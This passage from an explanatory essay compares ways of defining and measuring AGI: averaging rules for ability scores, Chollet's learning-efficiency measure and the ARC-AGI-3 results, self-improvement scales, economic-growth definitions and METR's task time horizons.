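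Suppose an engineer then raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 percent and changed nothing else. The ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60 percent, while the geometric mean would jump from 0 to 54 percent. The same change would look like a small improvement or a breakthrough, depending on which mean was used.

Fourati's own measure is a compromise between such rules. It uses the power mean, which for marks s₁ to s₁₀ is

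M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

M(p) is the ordinary average when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p is −1. The lower p is, the less a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Fourati calculates M(p) for many values of p between −1 and 1 and averages the results, which gives 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is based on an earlier set of scores that totalled 58 percent. The current scores give about 23 percent.

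This is a reasonable way to show that GPT-5's profile was lopsided, but the exact number means little. The formula does not work when a mark is zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. That is why the paper's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent when the true value is 0. With the present marks, a floor of one thousandth would give the same model 31 percent, one millionth gives 15, and one billionth would give 8. The range of p also matters, since averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45 percent.

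As outside support, Fourati points out that 24 percent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on the second ARC-AGI benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. But there is no reason for a percentage on a set of puzzles to equal a percentage on a scale of human abilities, and a comparison that covers only two models can't establish much.

The score also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. The standard CHC list counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging the two and weighting the nine remaining abilities equally raises GPT-5's average from 57 to 61 percent. The strict rules are far more sensitive to how abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored zero on the card-sorting task, a part of on-the-spot reasoning worth one point out of a hundred. Fourati shows that this zero lowers its reasoning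 score from 70 percent to about 5 percent under an unweighted geometric mean. Strict rules also give odd results for people. A deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence.

Google DeepMind's more recent framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Morris, divides cognition into ten faculties. It proposes comparing a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and it reports the results as a profile instead of a total score. One landmark it describes is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. In effect this is a weakest-ability rule, and most adults would not meet it. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They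 are related, so the real share is larger, but it is still less than half.

These disputes disappear at a score of 100 percent, where Hendrycks and colleagues put AGI, because a system with full marks on everything gets 100 percent under every averaging rule. The choice of rule matters for any lower pass mark and for claims that a system is halfway to AGI. It can also matter for claims that AGI has arrived, since people often make them about systems with obvious gaps. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only a loose performance standard supported the claim. Neither the DeepMind levels nor the Hendrycks score did. One person did all the scoring, so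 this is more an illustration than a finding, but it shows that the claim depended heavily on the word "many".

### The snapshot objection

All of these rules combine scores taken at a single point in time. Critics of thresholds object that this leaves out how a system changes afterward, which they consider the most important thing about an intelligent system.

Suppose two accounting systems do equally well on every bookkeeping task in January, but only one learns from each month's work. By December, that system can do the finance director's job, while the other still makes the same mistakes. In January they had the same value of C, so they passed the same thresholds. An employer choosing between them, or a regulator deciding which to watch, would care more about the difference in learning than about their equal capability in January.

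A frozen system's score can even fall without the system changing. The general knowledge test of Hendrycks and colleagues includes a question about who is president of the United States. A model that answered correctly at release will be wrong after the next change of president unless it can look up or learn the new name.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) describes a related difficulty as "the Snapshot Problem". In a hypothetical example, a model scores 70 percent on a reasoning test, then 30 percent on similar problems in a new session a day later, which raises the question of which score belongs in an evaluation. The concern here is that an ability may not last, whereas in the accounting example it is that the test can't detect growth.

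In Burtsev's model, a system could cross the AGI threshold during slow, steady progress, a burst of self-improvement that soon fades, or a rapid rise to superintelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a checklist of skills is the wrong target and that researchers should measure how quickly a system acquires new ones.

### Learning as something to test

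A capability threshold can include learning, because learning is itself an ability. Morris and colleagues include it because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. They define general systems as ones that handle a wide range of tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Testing for learning is compatible with their rule against judging processes, because an examiner can choose a skill the system lacks, let it practise, and see whether it can then do the task, without knowing how the learning works.

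But this reply has a gap. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn a "key prerequisite" for generality, yet they leave open whether a test for AGI should make any particular tasks compulsory. If none are, a system could fail every learning task and still pass enough of the others. The imagined Graduate might then qualify as AGI if learning made up only a small part of the list. Making the learning tasks compulsory would close this gap and fit better with the paper's view of learning as a prerequisite.

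The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues more clearly requires learning. Its tests of memory storage include recalling the name of someone met yesterday, summarising the end of a draft read the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. These tests are worth ten points, and the card-sorting task, which tests learning within a single sitting, is worth one more. A system that can't retain anything new therefore can't score above 90 percent, so it can't reach the 100 percent the definition requires for AGI. Their warning that a system could score 90 percent and still have amnesia applies to people who treat that score as nearly AGI.

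The zero scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show that these tests can detect a frozen model. *Continual Learning*, a blog post on the framework, concludes from them that there has been no measurable progress on long-term storage. But two models are weak evidence for a trend, and the scale can't register improvements too small to raise a score above zero.

Burnell and colleagues treat learning and memory as two separate faculties, so a system has to do well on both. They distinguish failing to take in a new fact from taking it in and later forgetting it. They list six kinds of learning, including learning by watching others and learning from reward and punishment. They note that many current systems learn only during training or within a single conversation, and say that a truly adaptable system should retain what it learns over time. But they admit that the lack of good tests of learning is among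 the large gaps in existing benchmarks. Their work, published in March 2026, is mainly a plan for testing systems, and the only profiles it includes are of hypothetical ones.

Anyone who runs these memory tests on a recent product must decide what counts as remembering, because many AI products now save notes between sessions, as the Graduate did. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its notes, and would give the human volunteers the same tools. Under the rule that only capabilities count, not processes, it doesn't matter whether a memory is stored in the model or in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, and are suspicious of workarounds.

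Part of this disagreement can be tested. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that holding everything in a long working text takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, a test lasting several weeks would reveal which systems rely on this workaround, without the examiner having to look inside them. If a system with a good set of notes passed that test, it would be hard to say what it was missing.

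### What a threshold cannot test

All three capability-threshold frameworks include learning, though Morris and colleagues leave open how much weight it gets. The objection that these thresholds ignore learning has more force when applied to how long the learning goes on.

The Hendrycks framework's examples of memory storage cover up to about a week. A system that learns well for a month, until new memories start to overwrite old ones, would get the same full marks as one that keeps learning for years. A longer test would detect that failure but miss a system that stops learning after a year, and an employer or a government can't wait ten years for a result.

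Repeating a capability test gives a rate of improvement, but it is one system's rate only if all the scores come from that system. The thirty-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 reflects the field's progress, because GPT-5 is a new model. Even repeated scores for a single system show only that it has improved so far, and learning often levels off.

Defenders of thresholds can argue that a system's current ability and its growth are different quantities, and that each needs its own measurement. A driving test establishes that someone can drive today, and it doesn't need to predict whether they will drive better in ten years. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point, describing the DeepMind levels, the Hendrycks score and Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns as "three quantities", not three estimates of one. This is a good defence of thresholds as measurements, but a weaker defence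 of using one as the whole meaning of AGI, because many people who ask whether AGI has arrived want to know what will happen afterwards.

It is even harder to tell from a capability threshold whether improvement feeds itself. None of the ten abilities in the Hendrycks framework is AI research, and the paper gives AI that can do all of its own research and development a separate name. An examiner could add a test of AI research by asking a system to improve its own code and setting a pass mark for the result. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) measures "self-revision", among other things, and describes it as beyond the scope of CHC abilities.

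Passing a test of self-improvement would show that the system can improve itself, but not that the improvement would continue. Suppose one copy of the Builder, the system that designs its own successors, works on a method with many easy improvements left, while an identical copy works on a method that is almost exhausted. Because the copies are identical, they get the same score on any capability test. The first copy's successors keep getting better at a steady pace with the same number of chips, while the second copy's successors soon need ten times as many for each further step.

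## Can AGI be defined by how efficiently a system learns?

One answer to the snapshot objection is to measure learning itself and treat skill as its by-product. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by training it on unlimited examples. A program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games may be hopeless at a newly invented game, and nobody could tell this from its chess rating.

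Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how well a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. On this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree and is always relative to some range of tasks. He compares it to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb but couldn't survive on the surface of Venus, and human minds are just as unsuited to most conceivable problems.

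### Equal skill, unequal experience

Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training, and gives more weight to tasks that people value. Without those averages and weights, the score for one task is

intelligence = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the information needed for the task that the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant information the system received while learning, measured on the same scale and counting only what was new to it when received. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the test requires beyond what the system started with and what was enough to do well during practice. If the simplest method that works during practice also works in the test, the difficulty is zero, and even a perfect performance scores zero.

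Suppose two programs learn a new card game and both reach a skill of 0.8. Each began with 0.2 of the information it needed, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The first program absorbs each lesson at once, and its experience adds up to 0.6. The second needs many repeats of the same lessons, and each repeat counts as new information until the program has absorbed it, so its experience adds up to 3. The first program scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5, and the second scores (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 3) = 0.125. The two play equally well, but on this measure the first is four times as intelligent, at least at this game.

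A third program plays equally well because its author wrote nine-tenths of the strategy into it. Its priors are 0.9 and its experience is 0.1. The difficulty can't be more than 0.1, because the program already contained everything else, so the program scores at most 0.08.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for real systems. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce the solution, and no general method can find that program in every case. He suggests using approximations and building tests that hold priors and experience roughly equal for all test-takers.

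Chollet's formula also leaves out computing power, time and energy, although he says researchers could add them. For simplicity, he assumes that a system starts each task afresh, so continual learning doesn't raise its score unless someone extends the formula.

It is also unclear whether the formula should score a trained model or the process that trained it. Chollet separates the "intelligent system", which does the learning, from the "skill program" it produces. One of his examples of an intelligent system is a procedure for training neural networks to play games, and the trained network is the skill program. On a strict reading, then, a frozen language model has skill, but the intelligence belongs to the process that trained it. However, current models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game during a conversation, so they do some learning themselves.

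*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique in the form of a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Most people would consider a doctor intelligent if she became the best diagnostician in the country, even if it took her forty years. Chollet would reply that her diagnoses show skill, which he distinguishes from intelligence. He offers his definition as a useful goal for researchers, not as the one true definition.

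### Adaptation instead of generality

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, had already proposed a definition based on learning. He defines intelligence as adaptation by a system with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and processing power, must respond in time, and may face tasks its designers didn't foresee. A program that looks up the perfect move in a complete table isn't intelligent on this definition, because it already has all the knowledge and resources it needs.

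Wang makes limited time and computing power part of the definition, whereas Chollet's formula leaves them out. Wang also doesn't use humans as the reference point, although Chollet thinks anyone measuring general intelligence has to. Wang's definition describes the conditions under which intelligence operates, but it doesn't by itself give a number for comparing two systems.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and three colleagues want to drop the term AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people only seem general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They conclude that humans are bad at chess, because an ordinary computer can easily beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that brains are "extremely general" because they could in principle learn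 anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the proposed replacement for AGI, is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. It is measured by how fast it learns, and the definition doesn't specify what counts as useful.

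Speed could be measured in hours, practice attempts or computing power, and the choice affects which system counts as the faster learner. A program that plays a million practice games overnight learns quickly when measured in hours but very slowly when measured in games. LeCun and his colleagues mention this kind of self-play approvingly, as a route to superhuman ability that doesn't rely on imitating people. For Chollet, the program's skill would come from extensive experience rather than efficient learning. The two proposals sound almost identical, but they could rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

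### Counting moves in an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run his benchmarks, would call a system AGI if it could learn everything that people can, as efficiently as they do. Its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and infers the rule that turns one into the other. No two puzzles were the same, and the official test puzzles were secret, so that nobody could get a high score by practising.

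This protection eventually weakened. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its answers and train on the results. *ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of numbers without naming the benchmark or explaining which colour each number stood for, the model's reasoning still used the correct colours.

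The third benchmark therefore uses interactive games, and the designers deliberately made the secret ones unlike the 25 public ones. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or what the goal is. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics the player has discovered.

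Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the middle performance among the people who completed it. The AI's score for the level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 50 scores 4 percent. The tester stops the AI at about five times the baseline. Later levels count more, and an AI can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline. An AI passes the benchmark if it averages at least human efficiency on secret games it has never seen.

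This is a practical substitute for Chollet's formula. The number of actions stands in for experience, and the designers try to control priors by using only basic ideas such as objects, movement and symmetry.

But an action count includes both the moves spent learning a game and the moves needed to complete it. Suppose a level takes 30 moves for someone who already knows the rules, and a person new to the game finishes it in 40 and an AI in 50. The AI spent 20 moves learning the game, twice the person's 10, yet it scores 64 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* equated action efficiency with learning efficiency, which is only approximately true.

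The score also doesn't count the thinking a system does between moves, whereas Wang's definition would make limits on computing power and time part of the comparison. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one run of OpenAI's model cost about $26,000, or about $475 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 a game, before bonuses.

### From half a percent to 99.9

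The best scores rose very quickly in 2026.

| Month | System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Keeps reasoning between requests | 99.9% |

The first score was revised. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* originally reported 0.25 percent for Opus 4.6, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37 percent. ARC Prize later changed the baseline from the second-best of ten players to the middle performance, and Opus 4.6's score became 0.50 percent. At the end of October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still reported the September results for Astra.

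In the setup where it scored almost full marks, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The leading models tend either to get a game's rules completely wrong or to work them out and then play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even on games it solved.

It is less certain that the models became better learners in general. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games was public, so it could have trained the model on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a useful check, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, Witness. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 there than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game built from common mechanics, it output the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar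 way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

Ning says this pattern fits training on that type of game, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The Decoder also reports that ARC Prize credited the improvement to better reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right. If Ning is right, some of the score came from practice on similar games rather than from the efficient learning Chollet wants to measure, even if Anthropic had never seen the secret games.

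### What a system remembers between moves

Astra's two September scores come from the same model in different harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it becomes too long.

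OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

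The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. At maximum reasoning, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 98.6 percent in the adapter. With reasoning off, it still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter. In the standard harness, it scored higher with reasoning off (35.2 percent) than with low reasoning (17.5 percent). This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning puts more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

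So a low score on ARC-AGI-3 can mean that a system failed to work out the rules, or that it worked them out and then lost them. Astra's results show that a system's learning rate depends on its harness as well as on the model, but the adapter changes two things at once, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. They also don't show any gain in continual learning, because all of this memory operates within a single game. A model could use such memory perfectly and still score zero for long-term memory storage, which is what GPT-5 scored on the Hendrycks scale.

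ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which setup is fairer. ARC Prize has good reason to be suspicious of harnesses, because engineers can put their own intelligence into them. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a version of one game that it couldn't play at all without it. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

OpenAI's adapter is different because it stores a model's thoughts but contains no strategy for the games. Human players also remember why they made their last move, so the adapter is closer to the conditions in which people played, but the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness.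 Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups.

### A learning measure with a pass mark

Defining AGI by learning efficiency, L, requires choosing the level of L that counts as AGI, and ARC Prize chooses the human level. AGI then arrives when L first reaches that level, so this definition is a threshold, like the one on C. Both definitions require deciding which tasks to include and which people to compare with.

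Scores depend heavily on which people set the baseline. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making its models look good beside people, but the estimate is plausible because the baseline comes only from people who finished each level, and players get nothing for levels they don't finish. A score of 100 percent is therefore well above what a typical person achieves, although people can solve each game.

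Learning efficiency also depends on a threshold of skill. One student may reach a passable standard of French in a month, while another takes two years and becomes fluent. Which of them learned more efficiently depends on which standard counts. Chollet says that a fair comparison needs a fixed level of skill that both systems can reach. He treats the highest level a system can ever reach as a separate quantity, its "potential". For example, a system could learn every simple game in ten moves but never be able to learn calculus.

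A short test of learning can miss whether a system remembers what it learns, as the imagined Graduate and Apprentice show. People typically spent about seven minutes on an ARC-AGI-3 game, so the Graduate would probably do well, although it would forget the game by the next day. The Apprentice, which needs days to learn but then remembers, might fail. Most people who define AGI by learning would want the Apprentice to pass and the Graduate to fail.

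Astra's results on ARC Prize's benchmark prompted public claims that AGI had arrived, but the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems outside a test. ARC Prize says its purpose is to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it expects to write a new benchmark each time AI closes the gap on the old one.

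### Requiring improvement to continue

Some definitions require a system to keep improving over time. The most detailed is in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, which Przemyslaw Chojecki published in November 2025. The scale is named after Nikolai Kardashev, an astronomer who ranked civilisations by how much energy they can use. It runs from AAI-0 (software that follows a fixed script) to AAI-4 (full AGI) and AAI-5 (superintelligence).

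To reach a level, a system has to pass numerical thresholds, or "gates", on ten scales, including autonomy, planning, memory and self-revision. It also has to pass a gate for the self-improvement coefficient, κ, which is the growth in capability per unit of resources that the system itself decides to spend. If a system chooses to spend 100 units on improving itself and gains five points, κ is 0.05. Other gates require it to maintain its abilities when the software around it changes, and to extend them on its own.

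The measure of self-revision includes a control. Suppose an agent rewrites part of its own method and its test score rises from 60 to 70. Over the same period, an unmodified copy rises from 60 to 63, perhaps because the websites in the test became easier to use. The agent gets credit for only seven points:

(70 − 60) − (63 − 60) = 7

Chojecki also records how much of the change was the agent's own work. If the agent thought of the change, wrote 80 percent of the new code and automated 60 percent of the checks, its autonomy factor is 0.8 when the three stages have equal weight. The memory scale measures how quickly performance fades over days, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that fading.

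An independent auditor could check these quantities only if the developer provided a frozen copy of the earlier system, the full record of changes and an account of the resources each change used. Someone who could only send questions to the finished product might see that it had improved, but couldn't tell whether the agent or the company's engineers had improved it. Chojecki requires developers to preserve such records so that others can repeat the tests.

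Each scale needs a low and a high reference point, and two auditors who chose different ones could still reach different results. Chojecki suggests a well-tuned existing language model as one possible low point, but an agent would look worse against a strong model than against a weak one. The auditors would have to agree on the reference points in advance.

The paper demonstrates the scale with synthetic experiments rather than an audit of a real agent. The experiments show how the calculations work and illustrate where present systems might fall. Chojecki also proves that, under certain conditions, an AAI-3 agent that improves fast enough will eventually reach AAI-5. The proof can't establish that a real agent would keep improving at that pace.

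*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, identifies three ways in which current AI depends on its makers. Models need a lot of data to learn from a small, specialised set of documents, they rely on a finite supply of text written by people, and they use training methods that human researchers had to discover. By this account, a continually self-improving system has overcome all three limits.

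The idea combines two of the meanings people give to AGI, since the first limit concerns how quickly a system learns and the third concerns an improvement loop. Yang works on each limit separately. For the first, a model rewrites a small collection of documents in many ways and then trains on the results. For the second, a model generates extra training text from a fixed supply of human writing. For the third, an AI searches through more training methods than researchers could try by hand.

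Other researchers can check each of these by comparing models trained with and without the method. But a single successful comparison doesn't show that improvement is continual, and people designed the methods that Yang tested. Yang calls the work "a small step". Measuring recursive self-improvement was still an open problem in September 2026, when ARC Prize said it was exploring how its next benchmarks might do so.

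## Can AGI be defined by how fast the field is advancing?

Some economists and forecasters define the arrival of powerful AI by how much faster the world changes, usually measured by economic growth, regardless of what any single system can do or learn. Nordhaus put his "Singularity" at growth of 20 percent a year. Cunningham also quotes the researcher Tom Davidson (2021), who defined "explosive growth" as an increase of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 20 percent it would double in just under four years, and at 30 percent in a little over two and a half.

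Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2024) also use 30 percent, but they compare each year's output with the highest of any earlier year, which rules out recoveries. If a war cut world output from 100 to 70 and output recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown 36 percent that year, but the world would still be poorer than before the war.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test to distinguish a slow "takeoff", in which AI speeds up the whole economy over years, from a sudden breakthrough by a small group. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that is complete before the first one-year period in which it doubles. For example, takeoff is slow if yearly output runs 100, 110, 130, 160, 200 and then 400, but fast if it runs 100, 103, 106, 109, 113 and then 226. Even a slow takeoff requires average growth of about 19 percent a year for four years,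 which is close to Nordhaus's mark for a Singularity.

These definitions describe what AI might do to the economy, so none of them is strictly a definition of AGI. Economic output could change long after AI has the ability to change it. For example, if governments banned a system that could do every job, growth would stay at 3 percent.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses "transformative AI" for AI powerful enough to cause a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In 2021 he described one kind of AI that could cause such a change, which he called PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA would be one system or a collection of systems that can automate essentially everything people do to speed up science and technology. An AI could count as PASTA even if it were very bad at other work, such as teaching small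 children.

PASTA is therefore a capability threshold that Karnofsky chose for its expected effect on the speed of progress. Reaching it might not have that effect. Cunningham quotes Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023), who think automating research would accelerate an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own. Charles Jones (2026) expects tasks that are "weak links" to slow growth until machines can do the vast majority of them.

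### Timing tasks by human hours

Most discussion of fast AI progress is about ability rather than economic output, and ordinary benchmarks track ability poorly over many years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on a new benchmark can't be compared with scores on the easier one it replaced. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them.

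METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and 31 tasks take eight hours or more. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a system in which every repair exposes another fault, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as one long task.

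According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization times tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. These people are new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that a recent hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

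An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. A standard way to write such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitted parameter b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The other fitted parameter, h, is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50 percent. If h is eight hours and b is 0.7, the model has an 80 percent chance of success on two-hour tasks and a 20 percent chance on 32-hour tasks.

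The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon is about two and a quarter hours, on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

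### Seven months, four months or 89 days

METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and finds roughly exponential growth, with the horizon doubling at regular intervals. The doubling time depends on which years are included. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 196 days (about six and a half months) since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave that figure in June, and so did Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) in November. Newsroom America attributes the figure to METR's original plot, but METR estimated about seven months when it published that plot in March 2025.

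Over a year, the horizon becomes about 17 times as long if it doubles every 89 days (4.1 doublings) and eight times as long if it doubles every four months (three doublings). The last column of this table starts from the 320 minutes that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 in January.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | 320 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
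| Four months | 8 times | 43 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

With a doubling time of four months, the forecast after a year is about one working week; with 89 days, it is more than two working weeks. After two years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than four.

Changing the tasks also changes the trend. METR's previous collection of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. With the new collection, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, so the measured trend became steeper. METR thinks the new collection is better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend. In March it corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so the January figures are not exact.

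The trend is nevertheless more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error leaves the doubling time unchanged if it multiplies every horizon by the same number, but not if it affects only the hard tasks. If METR's fastest workers did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data.

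Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues, more basically, that the tasks are contrived and the human timings come from a very small, biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks don't involve working with others, for instance, and few punish mistakes. The second point casts more doubt on the claim that a model has a five-hour horizon than on the slope, for the reason ErnestScribbler's results illustrate.

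### Running out of long tasks

METR has warned since May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the method needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, so that it can place the model's horizon between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

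The human times are also uncertain for long tasks, since METR had measured them for only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. The tasks also overlap, with roughly 230 tasks falling into only about 80 families (METR, 2026). A few bad estimates can therefore change a strong model's result substantially.

On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some open-ended ones that require judgment. Progress on tasks that a computer can check continued to look exponential, but models did worse on the judgment tasks. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

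### Points instead of hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. An exam board can use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different papers, as long as enough pupils sat more than one.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025. A September 2026 update puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch finds that progress on several measures of ability clearly accelerated around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. But it warns that the speed-up may not extend to work whose results are hard to check, because reasoning models learn most easily from problems with checkable answers.

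A point on this index has no obvious meaning by itself. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months, and 14 points would be one every 4.3 months. These rates agree with the recent time-horizon estimates, which is reassuring but not independent evidence, because the rule comes from models in METR's sample.

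### Why a speed can't label a system

A law could define a model as AGI if it comes from an industry whose time horizons double every four months. A model released in June would qualify if the industry was advancing at that rate. If investors then pulled out in the autumn and progress slowed sharply, the model would no longer be AGI, even though it did exactly the same work as before.

The speed of progress is a property of the industry, and part of it comes from rising spending and cheaper computing power. The cause of a measured acceleration can also be unclear. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI, whereas Naam cites two economists who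 find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

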